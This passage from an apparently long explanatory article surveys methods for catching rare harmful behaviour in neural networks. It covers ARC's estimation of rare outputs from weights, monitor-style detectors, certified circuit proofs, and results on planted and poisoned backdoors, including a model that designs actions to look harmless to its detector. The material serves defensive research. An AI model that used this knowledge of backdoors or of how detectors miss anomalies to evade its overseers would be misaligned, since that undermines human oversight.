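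Matching sampling is also a very low standard for rare events. If an output has a small probability $p$, the variance is about $p$, so the squared error allowed is about $\varepsilon^2 p$. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $\varepsilon^2$. With a budget of a million samples, $\varepsilon^2$ is one in a million, so this estimator would meet the accuracy requirement for any event rarer than that. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

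### Beating sampling on wide random networks

The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple network that repeatedly multiplies by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as $\max(0, z)$ to each neuron. The task is to use a network's weights to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

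The algorithm tracks *cumulants*, which are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and how three neurons vary together. For a bell curve, the cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

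The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and updates them layer by layer. It uses an exact formula for multiplication by the weights. For the function at each neuron, it uses a polynomial approximation and keeps cumulants up to some order $K$, with a few extra terms. It then gets the average output from the final cumulants. This works well in wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions, so their total roughly follows a bell curve.

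For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. The researchers prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so its advantage grows with width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$.

In experiments at width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

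They also tested rare events by changing the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm had a typical error under 30 percent for events as rare as about one in 570,000, and beat all the baselines for events almost as rare as one in 57 million.

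So knowing a network's weights can give useful estimates of rare events without any examples of them, and the advantage over sampling grows as the events get rarer. But the rare event here is an ordinary sum that happens to be unusually large. Nobody planted a trigger in these networks, and their random weights are very unlikely to contain one by accident.

### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, invited the public to improve on these results. Contestants wrote programs that took the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Each program's score depended on its error and on how much of a fixed computing budget it used. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

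Sampling did better in the first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the entries, explains that many of these methods chose their inputs carefully instead of at random. One team cut the error of the published cumulant method by 77 percent, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a carefully spaced sample.

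The same team had more success combining the two approaches. It calculated statistics for the first nine layers from the weights and used them to correct a sampled estimate, which reduced the final error by about 18 percent.

Another entry shows that rare activations can matter a lot even to an average. To save computation, the contestant ran each network on 1,024 pilot inputs and dropped the neurons that were seldom active. Dropping those active on fewer than eight inputs did almost no harm. Raising the cutoff to 16 doubled the error, and raising it to 64 made the error more than 50 times larger.

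For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive, and it worked. In September, while the phase was still open, *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a contestant ranked around tenth, reported a cumulant method that scored about 200 times better than sampling. 504aldo used code written by Claude. Tracking only averages and covariances gave a squared error of about $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Adding third-order cumulants and approximate fourth-order ones reduced it to about $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$.

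The ratio of depth to width probably explains most of the reversal. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. This ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, which matches their own four-layer experiments. For $K = 3$, the change would lower the error limit by a factor of 512. The contest therefore supports mechanistic estimates for wide, shallow random networks, but gives no reason to expect them to beat sampling regardless of depth. It also tested only averages, so it provides little evidence about rare outputs.

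### Trained networks with 10 to 432 parameters

Training makes the problem much harder, even in tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are the three that ARC describes in detail:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimating the accuracy from the weights |
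|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No method that matches sampling |

The smallest network is a very good example of what ARC wants. With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC showed that the network's preference for one answer over the other is a weighted difference of the two numbers, with different weights in different regions. When the numbers are close, the two weights agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line between the answers is therefore very slightly tilted, and it answers wrongly in the thin wedge between that line and the correct one. The wedge covers about

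$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the possible inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. ARC worked this out without observing an error, and the calculation also shows which inputs cause errors. It explains the rare failure, predicts where it will occur and estimates how often.

ARC couldn't do the same for the network with 432 parameters. Checking every region is impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Instead, ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions and found five among the 16. One of them stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99 percent.

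ARC's understanding of the trained network was enough to design a better one, but not to calculate how often the original is wrong. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and small errors in describing each neuron add up. The network gets about one list in 21 wrong, so these failures aren't even rare. ARC says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a major research breakthrough.

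### What training changes

The two triggers in the mail sorter illustrate part of the difficulty. In the earlier example, the output was $x + 100\,t_1t_2$, where $x$ was 0 or 1 with equal chance and both triggers were on for one input in a million. If the triggers are independent of $x$, the two terms contribute separately to each cumulant of the output:

| Order of cumulant | From $x$ | From the triggers |
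|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 2 (variance) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.125 | 100 |

The triggers hardly affect the mean and variance (the first two cumulants) but dominate the fourth cumulant. A normal distribution fitted to the mean and variance would put the probability of an output above 50 at less than $10^{-2000}$, when the true probability is one in a million.

Tracking the fourth cumulant would reveal the problem here, but a layer with 1,000 neurons has tens of billions of different fourth-order cumulants, so the estimator would need a way to select which ones to track. ARC gives a similar reason why its algorithm doesn't yet work on trained networks. Low-order cumulants matter most in a random network, but training can make particular high-order ones much more important. ARC hopes that these could be identified in the advice, and that a program could update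 the advice after every training step. It compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. So far, ARC has the base case only for wide networks and doesn't have the update program.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, without running either on sample inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest their estimates may have become less reliable as the small network moved away from its random starting point.

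A more theoretical objection is that accurate estimates are impossible in general. Consider a logical formula with 100 clauses, each of which is true for 7 out of 8 random settings of its variables. If no two clauses share a variable, a random setting makes the whole formula true with probability $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in a million. If clauses share variables, computer scientists believe that even approximating the probability is infeasible in the worst case. A model could be built to cause harm exactly when its input satisfies such a formula.

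ARC replies that an estimate needs only as much information as the process that produced the model used. If somebody picked the formula at random, $(7/8)^{100}$ is a reasonable guess. If training picked a formula that is true unusually often, this guess could be far too low, but training must have used some information to find that formula, and an estimator that followed the training could use it too.

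This reply is good for a developer who trains a model from scratch, but less helpful to the mail company, which adapted somebody else's model and has only the finished weights. One ARC researcher notes that a program can probably be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs, and concludes that robust estimates require watching the training.

The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial case of turning structure into advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but these networks are much simpler than a language model.

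### What if the detector is wrong?

Even a perfect estimate of $\Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]$ covers only the catastrophes that the detector $C$ recognizes. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector and give it advantages. It could take more time than the model it judges, question that model about each part of a proposed action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

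Even a detector that recognized only one catastrophe in 1,000 could help expose a deliberately harmful model, unless the model could identify which harms the detector would never recognize. False alarms are a problem, as they are for probes. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in a million, a model with a real risk of one in a billion would look almost exactly like a harmless one. Better estimation can't separate the two, because the estimates would measure how often the detector flags an action rather than how often the model causes a catastrophe.

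ARC hopes to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an action looks harmless for the usual reasons or because the model designed it to look harmless. But the ARC researcher quoted above can't say how this would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC has mostly set this work aside for now. In 2024 it argued that it should work on estimation first, because it was more likely to fail at that than at specifying a catastrophe worth estimating.

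### Long answers and agents

ARC's results on random networks concern a single pass from input to output. A language model runs the same weights for every token it writes, and each run depends on the tokens before it. An agent may write thousands of tokens, use tools and read the results before it does anything harmful.

The closest problem ARC discusses is estimating the average output of a random recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step. In 2025, ARC had no solution and expected this to be much harder than the MLP case, because reusing weights allows complicated structure to develop. The AlgZoo networks that find the second-largest number are also recurrent, and the one ARC failed on takes only ten steps.

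Small errors could also build up over a long answer. If an estimate were 0.1 percent too high at each of 10,000 steps and the errors multiplied, the final probability would be about 22,000 times too high. An estimator would need to keep the errors from accumulating, or to estimate the probability of the whole answer at once.

ARC states the matching sampling principle for any program with a time limit, so in theory it also covers agents. But applying the conjecture to agents adds no evidence for it.

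An agent's behavior also depends on web pages, customers and other software, which nobody can deduce from its weights. ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from samples. The researcher argues that training may have shaped a model to fool its examiners, while nature has not been optimized to fool them. That seems reasonable for most of the email a company receives, but not for a message that an attacker wrote to make the agent misbehave.

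## Can an explanation be proved to hold on every input?

A mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if it misses a connection between two parts of a network, but a proof can't be wrong in this way. If someone proves that a circuit matches the mail sorter on every possible email, the circuit also matches it on the email with the error log, even if nobody has sampled such an email. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the claim doesn't rest on a sample.

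The claim has to be precise enough for a computer to check. A computer could check "The circuit's score is always within 2 of the sorter's" once someone specifies which inputs "always" covers. It couldn't check "The sorter never ignores a gas leak", because nobody has a formal definition of an email about a gas leak. Most proofs so far cover only a very small part of the inputs a model could receive.

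### Checking a circuit throughout a region

A neural-network verifier is a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$ and $z$ stays between −0.2 and 0.3 throughout the region, the neuron's output stays between 0 and 0.3. The verifier carries limits like these through the network to the output. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again.

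*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a verifier to compare circuits with image models. The researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full model, so that both receive the same input, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. If it analyzed them separately and found that both scores lie between 3 and 5, it could conclude only that they differ by at most 2, even if they were always equal. The property to prove is

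$$|f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{model}}(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_1, x_2 \text{ or } x_3$$

For classifiers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are test images of the same class, $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel may change, and $f$ is the score for the correct class. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, making a removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove the property. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked only the three images themselves. These are the average results:

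| Images | Components in network | Circuit size, images only | Circuits that hold throughout the region, images only | Circuit size, proved | Time, images only | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
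| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The proved circuits all hold throughout the region and are only slightly larger than the others. Most of the others fail on some input close to the images the search used to check them. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

These circuits were tested with everything outside them set to zero. In a second experiment, the researchers let the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region can produce, and again found circuits that provably stay close to the model. This partly addresses the concern that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation.

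But the regions are tiny. For digits, $\varepsilon$ was 0.01, and another person's handwritten 7 would differ from the test image by much more than that in many pixels, so the proof doesn't cover it. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average proved circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is nearly the whole network and so explains very little. And with a tolerance of $\delta = 2$, a circuit could satisfy the property and still give a different answer from the model.

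Text makes the problem worse because words are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead allows small changes to the vectors that represent the words. Its usual limits, 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other word, so the region of allowed changes around each prompt contains no other real prompt.

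Even so, the check can reveal fragile findings. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect repeated names. With a limit of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could prove that the main focus of attention stays the same on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. The failed proofs may just mean that the limits were too loose, but the second head still deserves a closer look. For deeper layers, they estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety factor, so those results are weaker than a strict proof.

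### Stability under changes to the dataset

Circuit searches often return a different circuit when the prompts change slightly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee stability against such changes in *Certified Circuits*. They run an existing search 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the dataset that leaves out each example with a probability of, say, 60 percent. They keep a component only if more than 95 percent of the runs select it, and rule it out only if more than 95 percent reject it. They treat any other component as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

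The guarantee follows from counting votes. If someone adds, removes or replaces one example, that example is present in only 40 percent of the runs, so it can change at most 40 percent of the votes. A majority of 95 percent would still be at least 55 percent. More generally, if $\tau$ is the required share of votes and $p_{\text{del}}$ the chance of deletion, the majority decision survives any $r$ edits, where

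$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, $r$ is 1. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and the researchers reached an $r$ of 59. Because they estimate the votes from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

The resulting circuits are often better as well as more stable. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best certified circuits classified 95 percent of images correctly using 34 percent of the components. The best ordinary circuits classified 83 percent correctly using 70 percent of the components.

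However, the guarantee covers datasets close to the original one, and it doesn't establish that the circuit matches the model on any particular input. It could even hinder a search for rare behavior. If a connection in the mail sorter matters only for error logs and the dataset has none, the method would certify that the connection doesn't belong in the circuit and that adding one email with an error log wouldn't change that. Anani and colleagues warn against mistaking certified circuits for complete accounts of a model.

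### Exact agreement on a list of prompts

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to find circuits that always give the right answer on two simple tasks: choosing the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, and doing the same for brackets. The model was about the size of GPT-2 small. The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second, found using more prompts, was right on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it used all 144 of the model's attention heads. A much smaller circuit for quotation marks missed one prompt in 512.

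Somani then made the model easier to verify by removing a normalization step that complicates proofs and replacing an attention head with a short program. The resulting circuit has three connections and provably chooses the right quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts. Running the circuit on all 1,280 would have shown this too, but the proof also covers small changes to the final activations on those prompts, which no finite number of tests could cover. The solver also found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

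So the proof covers only a specially built model and a fixed list of prompts. Engineers would need a proof mainly when they can't list every dangerous email in advance.

### Finding the largest disagreement

For some kinds of model, a computer can check every possible input exactly. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a model $f$ with a trusted reference model $f_0$, such as an older version that has been in use for years, and look for the input on which they differ most:

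$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of inputs to cover, which should include every input the model might receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. An input that occurs once in a billion cases counts as much as one that occurs every day, so rare behavior isn't averaged away.

Checking so many inputs is feasible only if the model has a convenient structure. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each input and gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. To compare two trees with 50 leaves each, a computer needs to check at most 2,500 pairs of leaves. If the mail sorter were a tree with a leaf for emails that have both an error log and an unusual subject line, the comparison would find that leaf even if no such email had ever arrived.

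Additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, are also easy to check. If both models are additive, so is their difference, and a computer can find the worst value of each feature separately. With 20 features that each take 10 values, this takes 200 steps, even though there are $10^{20}$ possible inputs. But an additive model couldn't contain the two-trigger fault, because it can't make the effect of one feature depend on another.

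A test on mortgage data compared a new additive model with a reference decision tree. The new model's predicted chance of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments were more than 52 percent of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, but the new model favored them because they had requested preapproval. On income data, the method revealed a strange dip in a model's predictions for people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759.

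The new model may be better, so a large disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. The method produces an actual input that an expert can examine, but it doesn't estimate how often such inputs occur.

This approach also doesn't yet work for language models. For collections of many decision trees, Wei and colleagues could in general calculate only upper and lower limits on the largest disagreement, and they left methods designed for neural networks to future research. Searching by trying inputs is always possible, but it becomes very slow as the number of features grows. Even for models with 20 features that are smooth within a few known regions, their guarantee requires about four million times as many tries to halve the remaining error.

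### Shorter proofs from better understanding

We can prove how accurate a small enough network is by running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the network could shorten the proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks attend much more to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to most.

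The researchers used this account to reduce the number of cases they had to check from roughly $64^4$ to roughly $64^3$. The output depends on a weighted mixture of the numbers in the list, and they proved that if the network is right on certain simpler lists, it is also right on the mixture. For the list 5, 17, 40, 12, for instance, it is enough to check the lists that end in 12 and otherwise contain only 40, 12 and one of the other two numbers.

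The second step uses the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The proof can therefore treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume the worst about them. These are the average results:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
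| Also group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the figure by less than 5 percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the figure by another 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, so the figures are lower because there were things the researchers didn't understand well enough to use in the proof.

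A proof has to cover the worst case, so instead of resampling the unexplained activations, it gives them whatever values cause the most error. Suppose a network has 100 small errors, each of 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the directions are unrelated, the total will usually be around 0.1, but the proof must allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, each simplification was nearly right, but the worst combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

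This strictness makes the method a good test of an explanation, because nobody can raise the score by choosing a favorable ablation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

The proofs cover all 16.8 million lists, but they guarantee only average accuracy. A guarantee of at least 95.3 percent allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks actually give about 13,000. It also doesn't identify which lists the networks get wrong. In principle, the same kind of proof could bound the rate of harmful outputs. But if the bound were even 0.1 percentage points above the true rate, that gap would be 1,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk.

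Writing such proofs by hand for each model is also slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an earlier error, and $e_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double the error, 0.01 at one layer would become about 10 after ten more. Part of $e_l$ comes from treating features separately when they actually affect the same neuron, much as the two triggers combine in the mail sorter. The researchers tested this on small story-writing models. They obtained a meaningful bound for some individual layers, but the bound for a whole model was too loose to be useful.

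### Backdoors that no efficient analysis can find

Better methods may tighten these bounds, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain rare behavior that no efficient analysis can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this for classifiers whose trainer plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly by the same method on the same data, even with access to all the weights and random numbers.

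The limit applies to proofs as well as searches. If an efficient verifier could prove that the honest networks have no backdoor, it could also distinguish them from the backdoored ones, because it could never prove that false statement about a backdoored network. The theorem rules this out, so except in a negligible share of cases, an efficient verifier can't prove that an honest network has no backdoor.

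This doesn't mean that ordinary training produces such backdoors, or that every network is impossible to verify. A company that trains its own model with its own random numbers is safe from this attack. Developers can also choose designs that make proofs easier, as Somani did.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is more limited. If training on labeled examples installs a rule for recognizing triggers, then training has learned that rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and get a network that also recognizes the triggers. So this attacker can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

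Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

By the same reasoning, a fault that the mail sorter learned from mislabeled emails can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. But the defender in this argument already has labeled examples of the trigger, while the company has none and may not suspect that a trigger exists. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the randomness in training. The company can't rule out either, because it adapted someone else's model.
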